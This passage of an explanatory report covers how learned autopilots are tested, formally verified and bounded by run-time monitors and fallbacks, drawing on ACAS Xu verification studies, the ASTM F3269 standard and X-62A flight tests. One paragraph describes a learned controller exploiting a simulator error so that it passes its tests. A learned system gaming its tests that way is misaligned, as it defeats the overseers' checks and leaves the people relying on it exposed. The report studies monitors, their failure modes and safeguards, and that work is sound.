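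Estimates of how often rare events happen are especially sensitive to such assumptions. Suppose the strength of gusts follows a bell curve, and an autopilot fails only in gusts more than six standard deviations above the average. About one gust in a billion is that strong. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than in the model, such gusts are about 25 times as common. Engineers have plenty of measurements of ordinary gusts, but very few of gusts strong enough to make the autopilot fail.

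People are also hard to model. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots always obeyed an alert after a fixed delay, but the radar studies described earlier found that real pilots often respond late, weakly or not at all. The search therefore could not find accidents that begin this way. The simulated sensors also had no errors. However, Lee and colleagues believe that some of the failures they found are even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots would have received an earlier notice of nearby traffic and so would be less likely to turn suddenly towards the other aircraft.

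A more serious problem is a failure that nobody has included in the simulator. On Air France Flight 447, ice probably affected several airspeed tubes at about the same time. A simulator that gives each of three tubes an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of icing over on a flight would block all three only once in a trillion flights. If the same cloud can block them all, the true probability could be close to 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling would estimate the wrong probability very precisely, and adaptive stress testing would give the accident low priority because the simulator makes it so unlikely.

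Possible errors in a simulation can matter more than the failure rate it calculates. Suppose a simulation shows a catastrophic failure rate of one in 10 billion flight hours. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have left out a failure that occurs once in a million hours, that possibility adds one in a billion to the expected rate, which is ten times the simulated rate. Running the simulation for longer would not reduce this added risk.

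The physics of the simulated aircraft is another source of error, and is least reliable in some of the emergencies that matter most. In normal flight, lift increases almost in proportion to the angle at which the wing meets the air, and engineers can check their models closely against flight tests. In a stall, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing. The forces fluctuate, depend on how the aircraft entered the stall, and may differ between the two wings, which can make the aircraft roll suddenly. The same difficulties arise in many upsets, where an aircraft has pitched or rolled far outside its normal range. Flying an airliner deep into these conditions is dangerous, so engineers rely more on wind tunnels, calculations and extrapolation.

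Suppose a simulated airliner needs 3,000 feet to recover from a stall, but the real aircraft needs 5,000. Even if the autopilot recovered from 4,000 feet in a million simulations, the real aircraft would crash every time. The Intelligent Autopilot System's landings in 70-knot gusts were also simulated, and a real aircraft might behave differently.

Simulator errors are a particular risk for a learned autopilot if its developers train and test it in the same simulator. If the autopilot learns through reinforcement learning to use a manoeuvre that exploits an error in the aerodynamic model, it will pass its tests because of the same error. A separately built simulator could reveal the problem if its designers used different aerodynamic data.

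Engineers can also include the aerodynamic model among the disturbances, letting the search agent vary lift, drag and control response within a plausible range to find the smallest change that makes a recovery fail. The original success rate means little if an error of 5 percent is enough, but is more convincing if it takes 50 percent. This test still misses any effect that the model does not represent, such as a sudden roll if the model always gives both wings the same lift.

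A developer could avoid having to test the autopilot in stalls and upsets by excluding them from its operational design domain and designing it to disconnect before they occur. The pilots would then have to take over in the same kind of situation where conventional autopilots already hand back control.

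## Can the behaviour of a trained network be proved?

A test shows how a network responds to one input. Formal verification proves that a stated property holds for every input in a range, including those never tested. This is possible because a frozen model is a fixed formula. Researchers have developed many verification methods using one set of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions.

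### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, can advise an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. An early version of its precomputed table of turn advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, while GE Aerospace's latest flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

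The networks are trained on the table rather than on data from pilots or recorded flights. This makes them unusually easy to check, because the table contains a correct answer for each of its entries.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype, which takes seven inputs. The previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of 45 networks runs. That network receives the other five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

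Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call such a unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

A ReLU is "on" when it passes its total through and "off" when it outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm called simplex can quickly check whether that formula can break a given limit. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of states, which for 300 units is 2^300, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

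A network with two units shows how to handle this. Unit A receives the input *x*, unit B receives −*x*, and the output is their sum:

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. Looking at the units separately is not enough. Each can output up to 1, which shows only that *y* is at most 2. The engineer therefore looks for a violation in each combination:

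| Unit A | Unit B | Possible values of *x* | Output *y* | Can *y* exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 | No |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | *x* | No |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* | No |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | No |

No combination allows a violation, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1. If the limit had been 0.8, the second row would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

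The engineer needed only two of the four rows. If A is on, *x* can't be negative, so B contributes nothing. If A is off, *x* can't be positive, so A contributes nothing and *y* is −*x*. One guess about A therefore settles both units. In a large network, a few guesses can narrow the possible values so much that most other units have only one possible state.

Reluplex also delays guessing as long as it can. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same small network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. The algorithm starts with every value at zero and repairs one inconsistency at a time. It raises the output to 0.5, so A must output 0.5 and *x* must be 0.5. B then receives −0.5 and outputs zero, which is consistent. The search ends without any guesses. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex guessed a unit's state only after repairing that unit five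 times. The researchers found that guessing about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

This works well in many cases but not all. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that the computing time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

### What the proofs found

The researchers checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

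| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
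| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Timed out |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

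Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They judged the networks' behaviour on property 2 acceptable, which means the stated requirement was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

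Katz and colleagues also tested, in five situations, how far one network's inputs could change before its advice changed. In two of them, a change of 0.05 on the network's input scale could alter the advice, but they proved that no change of up to 0.025 would. Such a proof addresses the worry that a network might respond very differently to nearly identical inputs, but only for inputs close to the chosen situation.

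Verification has become much faster since 2017, partly because computers are faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems, which use the same ten properties, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found violations in 47. In 2017, completed proofs of property 1 took almost three hours on average.

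### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

These properties all concern the advice at a single moment. Suppose a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead. One second after the drone begins to turn, the positions have changed and the system may be using another of the 45 networks, which may advise turning back. The flight could end in a collision even if every piece of advice satisfied its property. To rule this out, a proof must cover the closed loop, including the motion of both aircraft.

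In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof under favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice immediately and exactly, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. A real system would have to cope with much more, so it should at least be safe under these conditions.

The researchers worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. To make the number of cases finite, they added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice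 that led to the later positions. The program repeated this until either no earlier position was possible, which proved the group safe, or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart. Aircraft that far apart are outside the system's range, so the program had found a complete path from normal flight to a near-collision.

The method usually took less than a minute to find a failing path. Bak and Tran replayed these paths on the original networks, without rounding, and the paths failed there too. In one case, a fast aircraft comes within range of a slow drone. The system commands a turn at once, but the drone is too slow to get clear. A longer range might solve this.

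In a more worrying case, another aircraft approaches from behind and the drone is already moving out of that aircraft's path. The system then turns the drone back into the path, creating a near-collision that would not have happened without the system.

In a third case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the other aircraft's direction passes through the point directly behind the drone, and the network's input for that direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the situation has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

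Random simulation was much less effective at finding such cases. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, 150 million simulations produced only about seven near-collisions, all with the drone flying below about 205 knots. The backward search found one at about 570 knots. Earlier simulations with imperfect sensors had put the probability of a near-collision at roughly 1 in 10,000, but it was unclear from them whether the sensors or the networks were responsible. Bak and Tran showed that the networks could fail even with perfect sensors.

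They did prove the rounded system safe when the drone flies at about 590 to 710 knots, a speed few drones reach. That proof took 32 minutes. They also proved the rounded system safe when both aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 110 to 120 knots. Neither proof covers the original networks, so a manufacturer relying on either proof would have to install the rounding step too. The analysis covers an early prototype, not the later ACAS Xu standard, and does not separate errors caused by compression from weaknesses in the original table.

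Another way to prove safety over a whole flight is to find a set of states that the aircraft can never leave. A verifier has to prove that no state in the set is a crash, and that one control step from any state in the set always keeps the aircraft in it. Because the same proof applies again at every step, it covers a flight of any length, provided that the model of the aircraft's motion is right. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 problems of this type in the 2026 competition, proving six and finding violations in six. The systems were small, with two to six state variables.

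### When the network receives a camera image

A closed-loop proof is harder for a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers with a clear physical meaning, whereas a camera network receives a value for each pixel, and no formula describes all the images that a camera could record from a given position.

Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems based on one solution, in which researchers trained a second network to generate taxiway images and connected it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other changes in the scene. A verifier can search every combination of these inputs within their ranges.

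The proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet taxiway in low sun, the proof does not apply to that scene. The competition problems also test only whether the controller stays close to a simpler linear approximation. This is a weaker property than safe taxiing, but proving it could be one step in a closed-loop proof.

### Safety nets: storing a correction for every known mistake

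Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, accept that a compressed network will make mistakes and store the correct advice for each one. They used simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. After training the networks, they ran them on every entry in the original tables and added each disagreement to a list of corrections. In flight, the system gives the stored advice if the situation is on the list and the network's advice if it isn't. In-flight monitors, by contrast, have to respond to dangers nobody has listed in advance.

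| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 megabytes | 1.4 megabytes |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 megabytes | 221.4 megabytes |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

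The system only has to give advice once a second, so speed is not an obstacle, although the researchers measured its speed on a powerful workstation, not on aircraft hardware.

The combined system is guaranteed to give the same advice as the table at every entry. Between entries, it rounds the situation to the nearest one. The table for turns has 41 values for the other aircraft's direction, or about one every 9 degrees, so the rounding can be considerable. The original systems interpolate between entries, so they may give different advice there. Christensen and colleagues describe a 2021 version for which agreement was also proved between entries, but only with both speeds fixed and for a single value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

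Agreement with the table also does not prove that the table keeps aircraft apart. If the table's advice is bad, the safety net reproduces it exactly. Showing that a sequence of correct table entries leads to a safe flight would still require a closed-loop analysis like Bak and Tran's.

The method saves less memory than it first appears to. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 gigabytes needed for an ACAS X table, but their simplified systems have much smaller tables, which keep only the best advice for each entry. That advice fits into one byte, so storing every entry would take about 2 megabytes for turns and 35 for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets use. The researchers estimate that a more compact list would reduce the larger system to about 20 megabytes. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which has roughly 1.2 billion entries for each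 network, but they did not test the method at that scale.

The method is hard to apply to a learned autopilot, mainly because it requires a correct answer for every table entry. Baomar and Bentley's networks, for example, learned from one recorded flight, and there is no table of what the captain would have done in every other situation.

### How large a network can current tools verify?

Competition results give the best overview. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams worked on 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in a second one. In 2026 the main track had 24 sets, and the winning tool settled 3,164 of their 3,373 problems. Some of the results from that year were:

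| Network's task | Parameters | What the tools had to check | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | Advice across wide ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates when sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Generating a road image and estimating a distance from it | 500,000 to 68 million | Estimates across small ranges of five inputs | 20 of 21 |
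| Classifying photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Whether small pixel changes alter the answer for one photograph | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tools did better on the image generators than on the much smaller photograph classifiers, partly because the generators have only five inputs and the classifiers have 3,072. The team that proposed the photograph problems had also left out the easiest ones. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems set for it allowed only one pixel to change. A proof that a classifier gives the right answer for slightly altered versions of one photograph is much weaker than a proof that a property holds in every situation in an operational design domain.

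Verification tools can be wrong. Of the 13 in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid example. The winner did so once. Rounding is part of the difficulty. Many verifiers are designed as if computers did exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and a borderline case can come out differently on different software. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions did not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked independently. This would help with certification because engineers would no longer have to trust a large and complicated verifier.

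### Deciding what to prove

All these methods need a property that someone has written as a formula. "Stay 500 feet apart" is easy to write. If ρ is the horizontal distance between two aircraft and τ is the time until they lose vertical separation, the following must never be true:

ρ < 500 feet and τ = 0

No agreed formula expresses the requirement that a network recognise when a flight is becoming dangerous. A developer could prove that small changes in the sensor readings never switch an alert on or off, but a network that never gives an alert would pass this test. The developer could also prove that the estimated risk never falls when the aircraft descends faster towards the ground. This property compares two runs of the same network, and a standard format for verification problems released in 2026 can express such comparisons. But a network that gave every flight the same low risk would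 also have this property.

To exclude such networks, the developer has to define when an alert is required, for instance when the aircraft is below a certain height and descending faster than a certain rate. A proof would then show that the network never misses a danger that meets this definition. This would be useful, particularly if the network replaced an existing warning system, but a hand-written rule could detect the same danger. The network was trained to recognise dangers that engineers had not managed to define.

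A more general definition would call a state dangerous if no control movement could prevent a crash within, say, the next 30 seconds. Given a mathematical model of the aircraft, this definition can be written as a precise formula, and it could work for terrain or some stalls. But even a complete proof would not cover dangers the model leaves out, such as a fuel leak or a crew confused about which autopilot mode is active.

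## Can a simpler system keep a learned autopilot within safe limits?

Engineers can limit what a learned autopilot does even if they can't prove how it will behave. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor checks the autopilot in flight, and a trusted fallback takes over when the aircraft gets close to a safety limit. Engineers must then verify the monitor and the fallback instead of the autopilot's neural network. Unlike the safety nets for ACAS Xu, this design doesn't need a list of the network's known mistakes.

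In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "Simplex architecture", which control engineers proposed in 1998. The Boeing 777 has a version with no learned components. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the 777's main controller is complex and highly optimised, but a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

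### Four parts and one rule

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | Proposes a command, many times a second |
| Monitor | Checks whether the aircraft could still recover after obeying it |
| Switch | Passes on either the learned controller's command or the fallback's |
| Fallback | Flies a simple recovery, such as levelling the wings and pulling up |

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the monitor does not depend on how the learned controller works internally. Verifying the monitor is therefore no harder when the network is large, and developers do not have to repeat the verification each time they retrain the network.

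The monitor must take over before the aircraft breaks a limit, while the fallback can still recover. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, for example, has not yet hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time.

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at 50 metres per second. The fallback takes 0.5 seconds to respond, then gives the aircraft an upward acceleration of 10 m/s². If *v* is the rate of descent, *t* the delay and *a* the acceleration, the aircraft loses this much height before it stops descending:

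height lost = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

It loses 25 metres during the delay and 125 metres during the pull-up, so the monitor must act by 150 metres plus a safety margin. The margin has to cover errors in the calculation:

| Situation | Height lost |
|---|---|
| As above | 150 m |
| The fallback takes 1 second to respond | 175 m |
| The upward acceleration is only 8 m/s² | 181 m |
| The learned controller steepens the dive by 5 m/s² until the fallback responds | 163 m |
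| All three problems together | 242 m |
| Original assumptions, but descending at 100 m/s | 550 m |

A margin of 40 metres would cover any one of the three problems but not all of them together. A margin of 92 metres would cover all three, but the monitor would then interrupt many descents that were still safe. Doubling the rate of descent more than triples the height lost, so the monitor has to recalculate the limit as the aircraft's speed changes rather than use a fixed minimum height.

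Real recoveries are too complicated for one short formula, so the monitor can simulate them in flight:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be one step later if it obeyed.
3. It simulates the fallback from that position.
4. If the simulated flight stays within the limits and ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain, such as circling at a safe height, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the fallback flies.

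The monitor accepts a command only if the fallback could recover safely from the position the command leads to. If the monitor rejects the next command, the fallback can therefore still recover safely from the aircraft's current position. This holds at every step, however bad the network's commands are, but it depends on accurate sensors and an accurate model of the aircraft.

The fallback can also be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback's paths in flight, so the fallback does not have to be proven safe in advance. If the fallback cannot find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check. In simulations, groups of F-16s with neural network controllers avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

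The aircraft also keeps moving while the monitor calculates. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, derive how far ahead a monitor must look. If it observes the aircraft every ε seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds to recover, the monitor must check the next *h* + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. In the example above, recovery takes 5.5 seconds, so a monitor that runs ten times a second must look 5.7 seconds ahead and complete each check within 0.1 seconds.

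Their monitor checks a region containing every path the system could take in that time, not just the most likely one. They tested it on a simulated satellite rendezvous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats fast calculations of this kind as a practical basis for deciding when to switch. However, greater uncertainty about the wind or the aircraft enlarges the region, which makes the monitor intervene earlier.

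A switch can also return control to the learned controller too soon. The learned controller may immediately steer towards the same limit again, and the two controllers then alternate, giving passengers a rough ride and wearing out the control surfaces. To avoid this, designers can keep the fallback in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition for handing control back.

Another option is a filter, which changes the learned controller's command as little as possible. If *m* is the height the aircraft has to spare above the point where it must recover, the filter could require:

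d*m*/d*t* ≥ −0.5 · *m*

When the aircraft is 100 metres from the limit, it may approach it at no more than 50 metres per second. At 10 metres, it may approach at no more than 5 metres per second, so it can get close to the limit but never cross it. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test called "Have Leash", in which a filter would prevent an aircraft flown by a neural network from hitting the aircraft it was joining in formation. They hoped it would be the first test of such a filter on a full-scale aircraft.

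### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this design into guidance for drones in 2017 and revised the guidance in 2021. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function", including learned software, that developers have not assured by accepted aviation methods.

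F3269 adds an input manager to the parts described above, which checks incoming data before the monitor and the fallback use it. For instance, it can test whether independent measurements agree with the known behaviour of the aircraft. The standard also distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the descent example, the ground is the limit and 150 metres plus the margin is the threshold. The aircraft can cross the threshold in normal operation, but if it crosses the limit, the run-time assurance system has failed.

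Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the revision, explain two of its main principles. First, the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level that the learned function would otherwise have needed. For full control of an airliner, this is level A, the strictest. Second, the learned function may operate only where a suitable monitor and fallback are both available. If a learned controller can fly at 80 to 250 knots but the fallback works only above 100, the designer must extend the fallback's speed range or restrict the learned controller to speeds above 100.

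Run-time assurance could help a learned controller meet the certification limit. Suppose the controller alone would cause a crash once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent it once in a million attempts. The combined rate is one crash in a billion flight hours. About 3 million independent simulated recoveries without a failure would support the one-in-a-million figure with 95 percent confidence, which is far more practical than flying 3 billion hours.

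However, if the fallback had to take over every hour, it could fail no more than once in a billion attempts, so the quality of the learned controller still matters. The calculation also assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail when it is needed than at other times, but ice that blocks the airspeed sensors could give false readings to the learned controller and the monitor at the same time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

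ASTM expected F3269 to help with functions that are hard to certify with traditional methods, but regulators still decide whether a particular aircraft design is acceptable.

### When several limits conflict

An aircraft may need separate monitors for terrain, other traffic and forbidden airspace, and their fallbacks can require different manoeuvres. NASA worked on this problem in its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which grew out of its research on automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighters. According to NASA, EVAA gives predictable, rule-based systems authority over the machine-learning components, which could then need a lower level of certification.

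Engineers tested an early version on small drones. A NASA presentation describes flights in which the goals of following a route, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a 600-foot obstacle conflicted. A component called the "Moral Compass" contains the rules for such cases. Hobbs and colleagues explain that EVAA deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. It might therefore enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

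Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace than one integrated system, but together they may choose a worse manoeuvre. An integrated system could look for a turn that avoids both the ground and a no-fly zone, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

The Covid-19 pandemic moved much of EVAA's later testing from aircraft to linked simulators, according to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021). NASA then delivered a version to other agencies and planned to fly it on two vertical-takeoff drones, Warwick reported in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*. Ancel (2024) describes a separate NASA flight campaign in which run-time-assured functions assessed hazards and commanded manoeuvres in response. These projects show that the parts can work together in flight, but not how often those parts would fail in airline service.

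### The X-62A flights

The best-known flights of learned controllers on a full-size aircraft used the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's modified F-16. Developers working for the US defence research agency DARPA first loaded their AI agents into the aircraft in December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The agents had previously fought only in simulators.

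The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. That September, an agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored the systems and switched between agents, but never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often the agents won, and told reporters the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

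The aircraft had several layers of protection:

- The experimental software could use only part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, which left room for a recovery.
- If the aircraft broke a safety limit, automatic "safety trips" turned the experimental software off and restored the F-16's usual handling.
- The safety pilots could disconnect the agent independently and fly by hand.

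This protection let developers change the agents quickly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours.

The absence of pilot takeovers is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if the flights were independent and otherwise identical, a true takeover rate as high as 13 percent would be consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence. The officials also addressed only takeovers by pilots, not how often the automatic trips turned an agent off. The flights showed that engineers could test learned controllers under close supervision, but they did not show that the controllers would be safe without it.

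On 3 May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while its agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. By 2026 companies were flying AI software on other aircraft too. Breaking Defense (2026) described the eighth flight test of Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ programme, which uses a crewed demonstrator, the Model 437. Software from different companies controlled the aircraft in turn during a flight.

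The Air Force wants to apply lessons from the X-62A to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft and expects to buy more than a thousand of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. These aircraft will be uncrewed, so they won't have pilots on board, who are the X-62A's last layer of protection.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

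A monitor can also check for signs that the learned controller is in conditions unlike those in its training data, even if the aircraft is not yet near a limit. The simplest detectors measure how far the current readings are from that data. They check readings in combination, because a combination may be unusual even when each reading is normal on its own.

Take the aircraft's pitch and its rate of descent. In ordinary flight, an aircraft with its nose high is usually climbing, so the two tend to move in opposite directions. If *p* and *d* are the pitch and descent rate, each in standard deviations from its average, and ρ is the correlation between them, a common measure of unfamiliarity is:

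*D*² = (*p*² + *d*² − 2ρ*pd*) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is −0.8. A climbing aircraft with *p* = 1.5 and *d* = −1.5 scores 2.5. An aircraft that is descending with its nose equally high, with *p* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.5, scores 22.5. Each reading is ordinary on its own, but the combination is unusual and could be a sign of a stall. The formula doesn't work well on raw camera images because they contain too many pixels, so researchers may instead measure distances between the network's internal representations of images, or compare the outputs of several networks.

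There appears to be no published figure for how often such detectors catch unfamiliar emergencies in real flight. A detector that checks readings ten times a second and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal ones would raise 36 false flags an hour. The monitor may therefore have to wait for several flags in a row, which shortens the lead time. To estimate the catch rate, a developer could leave icing out of the training data and test whether the detector notices it, but success would be little evidence that it would also notice a fuel leak or a damaged wing.

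*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists unfamiliar events as an open challenge for control systems. It adds that monitoring during operation lacks ground truth, meaning that the monitor has no correct answer to check against in flight.

A detector of unfamiliar situations is more useful as an extra trigger for the fallback than as proof that the learned controller is safe whenever there is no alarm. An unfamiliar situation may be harmless, like many of the oddities in flight-recorder data, and a network can make mistakes in familiar situations, as the ACAS Xu networks did. A sensor stuck at a plausible value may also look familiar.

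### How the design copes with an emergency

A monitor with perfect logic can still fail if its sensors are faulty. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example acts at 180 metres, which includes a 30-metre margin, but the altimeter reads 50 metres too high. The fallback then takes over at a true height of 130 metres, and the aircraft hits the ground while still descending at 20 metres per second.

Designers respond by comparing independent sensors and adding a monitor for failures. Comparing sensors helps if one disagrees with the others, but less if they all fail in the same way, as the airspeed tubes may have done on Air France Flight 447. A failure monitor can stop the fallback from acting on bad data. Hobbs and colleagues describe a faulty navigation system that could make an aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Blocking the fallback prevents that accident but also removes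 its protection while the sensors are unreliable.

Damage creates a different problem, because the fallback may no longer work as the monitor predicts. If the damaged aircraft can accelerate upwards at only 5 m/s², it needs 275 metres to recover. If the monitor still waits until 180 metres to act, the aircraft would hit the ground at about 31 metres per second, even with perfect sensors.

A monitor that simulates the recovery in flight can use new values for lift and control response, provided the damage has been measured correctly. Designers can also provide several fallbacks. If both engines fail, the aircraft cannot circle at a constant height, so it needs a fallback that finds somewhere to land. NASA included a forced-landing system for small drones in the work that led to EVAA, and referred to the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. A drone, unlike an airliner, can also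 be made to end its flight over unpopulated land. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone study in which the system does this if the drone leaves its permitted area.

Fallbacks can also protect different levels of control. One might keep the aircraft stable if the network moves the control surfaces badly, while another might reject an unsafe route. F3269 includes an example from a software specialist at the FAA in which run-time assurance limits a learned autopilot and the pilot serves as a second fallback. The pilot can handle situations that the automatic fallback can't, but needs more time. In the example, the aircraft would need 150 metres to recover with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and 375 metres with a reaction time of 5 seconds.

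Each added layer can also fail. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for control actions that are missing when needed, given in the wrong circumstances, badly timed, or last too long or not long enough. A fallback can fail in all of these ways, for instance by ending a pull-up before the aircraft is clear of the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues write that run-time assurance is "not a panacea", because it adds cost, complexity and parts to certify. They recommend against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

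Supporters of learned autopilots want them mainly for the unusual situations in which conventional autopilots disconnect, but a simple fallback is likely to be least reliable in those same situations. The designers answer that the fallback only has to keep the aircraft safe, even if that means abandoning the route or the landing. This is a good answer when a safe manoeuvre exists, as it usually does for an intact aircraft approaching a mountain. It is much weaker for an aircraft with a fire on board, which has to land soon and can't stay safe by circling.

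A monitor also can't determine whether an early intervention was needed. Suppose a learned system predicts an engine failure and diverts the aircraft to a nearby airport. The monitor checks only the aircraft's height, speed and distance from other traffic, so it would allow a safe diversion even if the engine would not have failed. If the system misses a real engine problem, the monitor may not react until the aircraft approaches a limit, when it is too late for an early warning. A developer who claims that the system recognises emergencies early still has to measure its missed and unneeded alerts separately.

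## What happens when the aircraft acts before the pilots see the danger?

An alert leaves the decision with the pilots. A system that acts by itself saves the seconds they would need to respond, but if it is wrong, they have to deal with a manoeuvre they did not expect. No learned system appears to have approval to act by itself in a civil aircraft, so the evidence comes from four systems that use only hand-written rules. Auto GCAS has saved fighter pilots, while MCAS contributed to two airliner crashes. A protection system on Qantas Flight 72 pitched the aircraft down in cruise and injured more than 100 people. Garmin Autoland landed a business aircraft while its conscious pilots watched.

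### Auto GCAS: acting after the pilot should have

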